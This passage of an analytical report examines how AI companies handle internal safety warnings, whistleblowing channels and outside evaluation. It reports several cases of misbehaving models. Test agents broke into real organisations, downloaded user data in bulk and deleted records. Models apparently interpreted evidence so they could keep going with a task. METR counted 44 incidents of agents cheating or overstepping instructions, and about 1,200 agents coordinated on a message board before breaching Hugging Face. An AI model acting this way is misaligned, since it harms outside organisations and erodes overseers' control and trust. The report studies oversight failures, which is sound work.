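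OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will refer a case, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under the new protocol if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April 2026 Altman apologised to the town.

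O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining the new criteria with experts "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes had taken effect and got no answer. The date matters because, if the criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to cases it had already closed, and might have sent this one to the police before the attack. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Canada's AI minister asked for such a review, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year.

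British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but the police would have had to find something they could act on, and then stop an attack that was still eight months away. In arguing that Canadian courts should hear the cases, OpenAI has pointed out that they also involve local policing, mental health treatment and firearms regulation. It now also argues that it had no duty to warn the police. If the judge agrees, OpenAI will remain free, at least under this area of law, to set its own threshold for warning them.

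### Meta's chatbots and minors

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with minors. That August, Reuters described an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, although some of them might have been expected to object. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called such examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

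Internal documents indicate that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff had warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed the documents in a lawsuit over child safety on Facebook and Instagram, and Reuters described them in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

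The clearest evidence of an overruled warning is a March 2024 exchange between two Meta employees, which Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes from the same reporting. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, "stating Mark's decision". The messages also mention work on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, expressed some of the same concerns in an email.

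Zuckerberg supported some of the restrictions staff wanted. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that even the documents the state selected showed Zuckerberg directing that "explicit AIs shouldn't be available to younger users" and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romantic purposes. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed both explicit conversations with minors and the parental controls. These positions did not rule out romantic conversations with minors that stopped short of being explicit. A chatbot may not reliably keep such conversations from becoming explicit, and parental controls would have been a second safeguard.

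Torrez chose which documents to file, and they include messages from several employees but none from Zuckerberg, as The Western Journal notes. The phrase "Mark's decision" is therefore an employee's report of what managers said Zuckerberg had decided. It may well be accurate, but managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument, and a third-hand claim can sound confident, as Sutskever's memo about Altman showed.

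The trial produced further evidence in February 2026. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that in Meta's own tests, its chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70 percent of the time. Testers usually try to provoke bad answers, so this figure does not measure how often ordinary users got them. A bad test result also does not mean that anyone ignored it, since a company may respond properly by holding the product back.

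In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law, according to Fortune (2026). The case covered much more than chatbots, so the verdict does not settle who was right about parental controls. Meta had already changed its position before the verdict. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to switch off its AI characters, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to them while it built a new version.

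### The reasons for overruling

| Decision | Basis of the warning | What weighed against it | Time until the company changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the GPT-4o update | Some testers' impression that it felt off | Good test scores and users' approval | Four days |
| Make no police referral | Reviewers' reading of the user's chats | Privacy, and a rule that required imminent danger | At most eight months |
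| Refuse parental controls at Meta | Staff's concern about sexual conversations with minors | Apparently, a preference for fewer restrictions | About 19 months |

The GPT-4o dispute was about facts, and a sycophancy test could have settled it by either supporting the testers or showing that they were worrying about style. When numbers and experienced judgement conflict, someone should ask whether the numbers measure what the experts are worried about, and in this case the numbers did not.

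Better measurement would have helped less with the Tumbler Ridge account. Even if OpenAI had known the exact probability that the user would attack someone, it would still have needed to decide what probability justifies giving a private conversation to the police. Privacy was a serious reason for caution. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else, and some use it to write violent fiction. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that represents the victims, cites OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could distress young people. Geist, a privacy scholar, would rather companies be open about their rules than report more users to the police.

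But a company that cites its users' privacy may also be protecting itself, since referrals can alarm customers and attract publicity. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the people who examine AI safety systems are the same people who profit from them. An outside body without that financial interest could set the threshold for referrals, or OpenAI could publish the threshold and the number of referrals it makes.

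Meta's decision is the hardest of the three to defend based on public information. Parental controls would have left the product available to adults and to teenagers whose parents allowed it. A summary of a February 2024 meeting, included in the court documents, suggests that Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than staff had proposed and saw this as a matter of user choice. That argument is reasonable for adults but weaker for children, and parental controls would have given families more choice. Meta may have had better reasons, such as doubts about whether the controls would work, but it gave none in its published reply.

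### Allowing for hindsight

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it turned out badly. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to participants, who rated the same decision as worse when the patient had died than when the patient had recovered. Everyone who reads about Tumbler Ridge also knows the outcome when judging the decision that came before it.

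The warnings that become public are also an unusual sample. Suppose that OpenAI's reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and that five belong to people who will attack someone. The reviewers recommend reporting four of those five and 5 percent of the other accounts, or about 504 in total. If executives rejected every recommendation, they would be right about the danger in about 500 cases and wrong in four, and the public would hear only about those four.

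These figures are invented, but they show that a reviewer can be wrong more than 99 percent of the time and still be worth listening to, and that one terrible case is not enough to tell whether a threshold is too high. They do not show that executives should refuse, because a chance to stop four attacks might justify five hundred needless police enquiries.

The same problem applies to the GPT-4o testers' warning in April that the model felt off. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The warning was a strong signal if testers had said this only about the April update, but nearly worthless if they had said it about all five. OpenAI has not published what they said about the others.

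It is fairer to judge decision-makers by what they could easily have learned at the time and whether they could undo a mistake. OpenAI could withdraw a model within a day, which made the GPT-4o launch a more forgivable risk, although some users may have acted on bad advice in the meantime. When deciding whether to report someone to the police, however, it could not take back a report or undo an attack. A second opinion is worth more when both possible errors are permanent, and OpenAI now brings in outside expertise for difficult referrals. Meta could have added parental controls and removed them later if they proved useless.

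### Whether any board was told

No public document shows that independent directors heard about any of these disagreements before the decision. OpenAI's longer post-mortem on GPT-4o mentions neither the company's board nor its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it probably saw no reason to involve directors. O'Leary's letter about Tumbler Ridge does not mention the board either. Altman is a director as well as chief executive, so if the plaintiffs are right that he approved the decision, one board member knew.

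Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and controls a majority of shareholder votes. Directors who learned of the dispute could have questioned him and recorded their disagreement, but they could not have forced him out.

A board can reasonably decide how much danger justifies a police referral, or whether a product for children needs parental controls. It should not decide whether to report an individual user, and it would judge a chatbot's tone poorly. To set policy well, it needs to know how often executives reject staff recommendations for caution. OpenAI's directors could ask for a quarterly count of the accounts that reviewers wanted to report but the company did not, with a few of the closest cases attached. Executives would have to write down their reasons before anyone knew the outcome, which would also protect those who had rejected a warning for good reasons.

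## Incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and what outside evaluators found

The warnings about GPT-4o, the Tumbler Ridge account and Meta's chatbots each began when an employee noticed a problem. In the first half of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests, and apparently nobody at the four companies noticed for weeks or months.

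The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environments. Anthropic told its models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

### Break-ins that nobody had noticed

Anthropic began checking its past tests for break-ins only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all hacking tests that day. By the next day they had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. They notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, though they could not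 reach one of them. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

Anthropic took three months or more to discover the earliest break-in and then six days to tell the public. The tests ran without the monitoring Anthropic applies to its released models, so there was probably no alert for an on-call responder to judge. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic writes that it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the test logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly. In its post, Anthropic lists the outsiders it told but does not mention its board or its Responsible Scaling Officer.

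The July search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's staff found it in August because they had to gather a fuller set of transcripts for METR to examine, including some the search had skipped. Anthropic disclosed the break-in in early September, after a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had turned up nothing else as serious.

The press reported Meta's incident before the company disclosed it. On 5 August, The Information published Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cited people familiar with the matter and reported that the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in the same day and blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and would issue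 a report afterwards.

Google had three such incidents, all in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the company confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July.

| Company | When the break-ins happened | How the company found out | When the public found out |
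|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three incidents) | From April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | Gathering records for METR, August | Early September, from Anthropic |
| Meta | Probably May | Probably from Irregular, late July | 5 August, from the press |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, from the press |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection before Anthropic reviewed its records, so Google probably learned of its break-ins because of that review. Anthropic did the review because OpenAI had gone public about Hugging Face. Disclosure is usually the last step after a finding, but here one company's disclosure led others to their own findings.

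Google told the Journal that the break-ins did not warrant public disclosure because its model had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of such incidents, quotes this explanation and presumes that the newspaper had a tip. Google contacted the affected organisations, and Irregular's fault was already public by the end of July, so an earlier announcement would have done little to speed up its repair. But it would have let outsiders question the claim that nobody was harmed, and shown them seven weeks sooner that a fourth developer was involved.

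The UK government's AI Security Institute was quicker. Agents it was testing between 25 and 28 July targeted real people and organisations, and it published an incident report on 4 August.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the episode is more about how four companies managed one supplier than about their losing control of their models. That reasonably explains why the connection was open, but not why nobody noticed for so long. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side may have assumed the other was watching the logs.

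### Anthropic's second account

In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. The models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this.

Anthropic withdrew this judgement in September. Its staff had re-run the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence to see whether they would behave differently. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and would risk harm to finish a task. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

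The damage also looks worse in the later account. The July post said one model had gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. The September summary says this model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic says it wanted to publish quickly, which seems a reasonable trade, since it then had a public account to correct. Google's reason for staying silent depended on a similar early judgement about what its model had realised and when, but outsiders could not test that judgement until the Journal's report. How a finding is first labelled can also determine who examines it next. Engineers and the supplier would handle an operational fault, while alignment researchers would handle a misaligned model.

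Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. On 9 October it described further activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. The public learned who had been affected from the New York Times, which Willison quotes. Two sources told the newspaper that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form.

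### What evaluators learned from inside

METR first examined several companies at once before any of this was known. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered a long questionnaire about how they used and monitored these models.

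The report documents 44 incidents in which agents cheated or overstepped their instructions, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Somebody at the companies must have known about many of these incidents, and most readers had no way of learning about them until METR asked. But people answering a questionnaire can only report what they know. Anthropic's January break-in cannot have been among the 44, because nobody at the company discovered it until August.

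Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR, notes that METR also wrote a private report for each company. A private report can include details that a public one must omit, but whether it reaches the directors depends on the executives who receive it. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing a single model at release. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that led it.

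In March one METR employee also spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the monitoring system that staff relied on to find problems with the company's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testing exposed several weaknesses the company had not known about, and that at least one would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

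The investigation at OpenAI that summer was narrower. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about its data and again to supply a fuller set of transcripts after they had noted gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the company as very forthcoming.

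OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May sighting of the message board and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The on-call staff's decision of 27 June fell within those dates, but the agreed questions were about the agents. The outside team therefore described in detail how about 1,200 agents had organised themselves, but wrote almost nothing about how news of this passed between OpenAI's employees.

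OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR kept the right to say whether important material was missing, and said none was, except where its report noted otherwise. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check the claims in it.

METR's autumn work on Anthropic came closer to checking a company's claims about itself. On 20 October, it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR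 thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding those examples. But people who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view, and they could not have known it. A team lead's softened summary has the same effect on readers inside the company.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Using internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research, and said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed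 up too.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research that applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. The company and its evaluator seem to disagree about how much AI has already accelerated research, and outsiders can't easily judge who is right without the redacted evidence.

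### A second route through resident evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose making this kind of access permanent. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with much the same access as the company's own risk staff. They can test its systems, read its documents and incident logs, attend meetings and talk to employees. Under the proposal, evaluators would stay continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and keep editorial control. The developer could redact only sensitive information.

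A senior employee responsible for safety would have to review the evaluators' findings and oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can appoint some of the company's directors. As the practice matured, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if all else failed.

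This would give staff another way to pass on a finding. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an evaluator in conversation about concerns they have not raised with management, though they list this among the risks to a company's secrets. These conversations are probably the greatest benefit for the flow of findings. In late May, for example, a member of the OpenAI team that saw the message board might have mentioned it over lunch to an evaluator whose job was to take such concerns seriously.

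Outside evaluators add more when they can take a concern directly to the board's committee. In the earlier example, five people each passed on an awkward warning with probability 0.65, and it reached the committee 12 percent of the time. If a researcher instead tells an evaluator with the same probability, and the evaluator always reports to the committee, the warning arrives 65 percent of the time. If the evaluator can report only to a senior employee, who again passes it on with probability 0.65, the figure falls to 42 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why evaluators need to be able to approach the committee themselves, perhaps after a fixed number of days without a satisfactory answer.

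### Secrets, dependence and the right to refuse

Companies reasonably worry that evaluators working in their offices will overhear secrets. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators company laptops and only the access that comparable staff have, screening what they take away, and temporarily barring them from joining a competitor. They point out that the company's own employees can sometimes leave for a competitor immediately. A developer that already trusts its researchers with this material can probably trust a few vetted outsiders.

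It is harder to settle what staff may tell the evaluators, as Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI suggests. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers an investigation of at least eight weeks into the company's four break-ins and explicitly allows employees to share confidential information. Such written permission protects employees and also makes any real breach easier for the company to prove.

Evaluators' records may also end up in court. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California is suing OpenAI, which gives the company an obvious reason to limit what outsiders write down. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be worth little. They are right, but their argument is unlikely to persuade a company that is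 free to refuse an assessment.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, but acknowledges that they provide it with access and free use of their models. The free use in the OpenAI investigation was worth roughly $400,000. In a footnote to its report on that investigation, METR says it relies on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its conclusions.

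Charnock et al. suggest that evaluators' findings should be periodically reviewed by colleagues who do not work at the host company. METR's autumn reports are more reassuring, because METR criticised Anthropic openly while it still needed the company's cooperation. However, they do not show what METR would do if a company threatened to end the arrangement.

Access is also voluntary. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result, and one that never invites them avoids the risk of embarrassing findings. Continuous access removes the choice of timing, but the company can still end it. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and an operator can't remove them after an unwelcome report. Even with evaluators on site, staff may censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels evaluators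 can't see.

### The promises of September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the first to promise embedded evaluators. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host an outside team with ongoing access, desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk staff. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising employee-like access at OpenAI.

As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced which evaluators would receive this access, when they would start, or whether they could take a concern to the Safety and Security Committee. It may be preparing privately, since vetting people and agreeing on terms takes time. Anthropic has at least signed an agreement for METR's investigation of its break-ins and given METR internal data for the November assessment, but neither is the permanent team that Amodei described.

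## Noncompliance-reporting clauses in developers' safety policies

Permanent outside evaluators have mostly been promised but not yet put in place, so an employee who wants to get a finding past a manager usually depends on channels the company runs. At Anthropic and OpenAI, these include a way to file a *noncompliance report*, which warns that the company may be breaking its own safety policy. Anthropic's clause is easier to follow because the company has specified in writing what its directors must be told and when.

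By May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of potential noncompliance. Anthropic also promised to investigate reports, protect the people who made them from retaliation, and let reports about the officer go to board members. That November, the company still had no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). It published a separate policy on noncompliance reports in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the RSP, which sets the main requirements, took effect in July 2026. Anthropic still listed both it and the separate policy as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

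### One report, step by step

Suppose an Anthropic engineer discovers that monitoring has been off for two months on one group of AI agents the company uses internally. Anthropic's last risk report, its periodic assessment of the risks its models pose, described this monitoring as working. Her team lead knows about the gap but has left it out of the draft of the next report because a repair is nearly finished.

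She first has to work out whether this counts as noncompliance. Under the RSP, Anthropic must either keep its safeguards in line with what a risk report describes or track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later risk report. The gap in monitoring may therefore not be a breach, but leaving it out of the next report probably would be. Few engineers would know this. Anthropic notes in its change log that the February 2026 revision lets employees make informal inquiries about potential violations, which would probably suit her better than starting with a formal accusation.

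A person filing a report doesn't need proof, because the clause covers "potential noncompliance". Employees and directors can use the channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, examined the December 2025 version of the policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that the policy also seems to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

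Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial platform that many companies use. Before the policy was public, an Anthropic employee described the process in an online discussion. The employee found that the reporting link worked from outside the company, so someone could file from a personal device or after leaving. People who file can attach documents, and they receive a random password to log in later, add information and exchange messages with the investigator.

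Even if the platform hides the engineer's name, the details she reports could identify her. If only four people knew that monitoring was off, an investigator could make a good guess at who reported it. The employee conceded that Anthropic could do little about this beyond promising not to retaliate.

By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan held that post in December 2025, according to AIWI. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated, and document the report and its findings. The RSP gives no deadline.

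The officer has an interest in the outcome, because the officer and the chief executive sign off on each risk report. The engineer is asking the officer to investigate a draft that the officer will soon have to approve. This might help her, since most people would rather hear about an omission before they sign. It would help less if the officer had already approved an earlier report with the same omission.

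Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the company to let staff report noncompliance to at least one person other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

Much depends on which director receives the reports. The employee who described the earlier process said Daniela Amodei received them for the board. She is a co-founder and the company's president, and her brother Dario is chief executive. AIWI found that the December 2025 policy also sent reports about the officer to the president, and Anthropic (2026) still listed her in that role in July. The current RSP does not name anyone, so a president with a board seat would meet its requirement, although staff might reasonably want a director from outside management.

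The president may be a good choice for a complaint about the officer alone, because she has the authority to act and knows the company well. But the engineer's complaint could easily become one about the chief executive, who also approves the risk report, and the engineer would then need someone more independent of him. When others in the online discussion raised this problem, the employee said they would probably email another director and offered to suggest adding that option. Anthropic says the February 2026 revision expanded the reporting channels, which may have solved the problem.

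### What directors hear, and how soon

Anthropic must promptly notify the board if it determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public but does not have to. Because the company itself decides whether a report meets these two conditions, an officer who considered the gap in monitoring that the engineer reported immaterial would not need to notify the directors promptly.

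Every quarter the board receives an update on reports of potential noncompliance, including those the company did not substantiate. This is probably the most useful part of the clause, because an executive who dismisses a report cannot hide its existence from the directors without breaking the policy. But the RSP doesn't specify how much detail the update must contain. One line stating that staff had filed three reports and that none was substantiated might be enough to comply. A director who wanted more would have to ask for the reports, much as Helen Toner, at OpenAI, asked for proof that a safety board had approved three features.

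Quarterly updates also allow long delays. If the engineer filed her report the day after an update and the officer judged it immaterial, the board might not learn of it for about three months. By comparison, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about 46 days after staff first saw them using a message board.

Anthropic promises to protect anyone who reports noncompliance from retaliation. It also promises not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists. The RSP does not specify who would investigate if the engineer filed a report and then received a poor performance review. If the executives she had reported handled her retaliation complaint, she would have little reason to trust their answer.

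AIWI calls Anthropic's published policy partial because it leaves out misconduct unrelated to the RSP and some violations of law. Anthropic had not published its policies for those cases by December 2025, and AIWI was unsure how the policies related to one another.

Besides the RSP, Anthropic has another safety policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements. It covers hacking, harmful manipulation and the response to safety incidents. A breach of the framework is not automatically a breach of the RSP. An employee who had discovered one of the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests might well have had to work out which policy applied before knowing where to report it.

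### Decisions that need the board and the Trust

The engineer's complaint is about a risk report, one of the main ways Anthropic's directors learn how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its specialists draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans for development or release should go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

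Directors and trustees usually see a decision after executives have made it. They also receive the criticism of it, so they don't have to rely on a summary that might soften it. If a researcher wrote that the report understated a risk, they could read the comment, though perhaps too late to affect the decision.

The board and the Trust must both give explicit approval when *marginal risk* plays a major role in a decision to move forward. Marginal risk is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks. For example, if Anthropic concluded that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, but wanted to release it because three competitors already offered equally capable models, the two executives could not approve that risk report alone.

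Requiring approval makes sense because almost any release can look harmless compared with a competitor's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the rule as applying when a decision rests partly on marginal risk. The current wording is narrower, covering only decisions in which that argument plays a major role. The RSP does not specify who decides whether the role was major. If the executives do, they can avoid a vote by presenting the competitors' models as a minor consideration.

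The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, and over time they can elect a majority of its directors. In April 2026 the company gave them the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. They had not requested a review by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review in one situation, when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that an outside researcher couldn't judge whether its conclusions are right. A model is highly capable if it crosses the RSP's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, so its next risk report may well need an outside review. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report is redacted heavily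 enough to require one.

Employees who read the full version can help with this by comparing it with the public one. Until July, Anthropic shared unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely. That is a fair reason, but the change means fewer people can notice when the public version is misleading.

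The board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the Trust. Under the policy, a release normally needs only the officer's approval, so neither the board nor the Trust has to vote on a new model unless the marginal-risk argument arises.

### OpenAI's broader policy, and three companies that publish little

OpenAI handles reports of noncompliance under its Raising Concerns Policy, which it revised in January 2026. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the earlier version for offering few specific protections and for running its reporting channels through the legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. AIWI and a group of experts sent OpenAI detailed comments on that version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

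OpenAI treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional violations of AI safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally updates the employee who made the report within 30 days. In cases such as discrimination or retaliation, it may contact that employee again about a month after the investigation closes to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

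OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include noncompliance with the *Preparedness Framework*, gaps in its launch process and weak monitoring. Reports go to the Compliance team, which consults specialists and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this process and does not consider it a formal investigation. It would apparently handle a report that employees had accidentally skipped a required safety test this way, because the breach was not intentional.

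| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (as of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes, through an outside platform | Yes, through its Integrity Line | No full policy published |
| Recipient | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to the officer | Compliance team | No full policy published |
| Route to the board | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of serious substantiated ones | Compliance may escalate to the Safety and Security Committee | No full policy published |
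| Promise against retaliation | Yes | Yes, with a definition and penalties | In general codes of conduct at Google and Meta |
| Published statistics | None promised | None promised | None promised |

AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing or only fragments of their whistleblowing policies. The companies may have good internal systems, but outsiders can't check them, and employees deciding where to work can't compare them. Google's and Meta's general codes of conduct forbid retaliation, but they cover everything from bribery to harassment and give a researcher little idea of who would assess an alarming test result.

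OpenAI's promise of anonymity is fairly strong. The company says it cannot obtain the metadata that would identify someone who used the Integrity Line anonymously, though employees cannot verify this. Its definition of retaliation covers subtle treatment such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is necessary, because otherwise managers could not criticize anyone who had filed a report, but a hostile manager could easily use it as an excuse for retaliation.

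OpenAI's policy lets staff report to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first, and protects them if they do so in good faith. Evaluators such as METR are not public authorities, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were in dispute with the company over this sort of communication, and the policy gave them much less protection than it would have given someone who went to a state attorney general.

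### Evidence on whether the clauses work

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0 percent, for a practice the company did not mention, to 100 percent. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked the results for consistency.

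The governance score in SaferAI's study combines decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, transparency and risk culture, which includes whether staff can speak up. Anthropic scored highest with 49 percent, followed by G42, an Emirati company, with 38 percent and OpenAI with 35 percent. The median was 20 percent, and xAI scored 16 percent, Meta 15 percent and Google DeepMind 12 percent. SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, so G42's rank should be treated with a little caution.

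A company that adopted the best governance practice of every competitor would have scored 75 percent, so most could improve a lot by copying. But Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had promised in these documents, not how well the promises worked or whether companies kept them. A company that runs an excellent hotline under a separate policy would get little credit. Stelling and colleagues also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the company's promise to give the board quarterly updates.

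Numbers on how staff use the channels would be more informative. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often people experience retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and reviewing its system, which AIWI describes as a first for a frontier AI company, and has informally shared some usage information as part of a review with METR. About once a year, an outside reviewer must also check whether Anthropic followed the RSP's main procedures. That reviewer could presumably examine how quickly the company investigated reports and whether the board received its updates.

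AIWI also cites figures on internal reporting from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2021, 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first raised the matter inside their company, while 95 percent of the retaliation cases that the commission documented involved people who had done so. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the real ratio could be quite different. A higher risk for people who report internally is plausible, because an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it does not know about.

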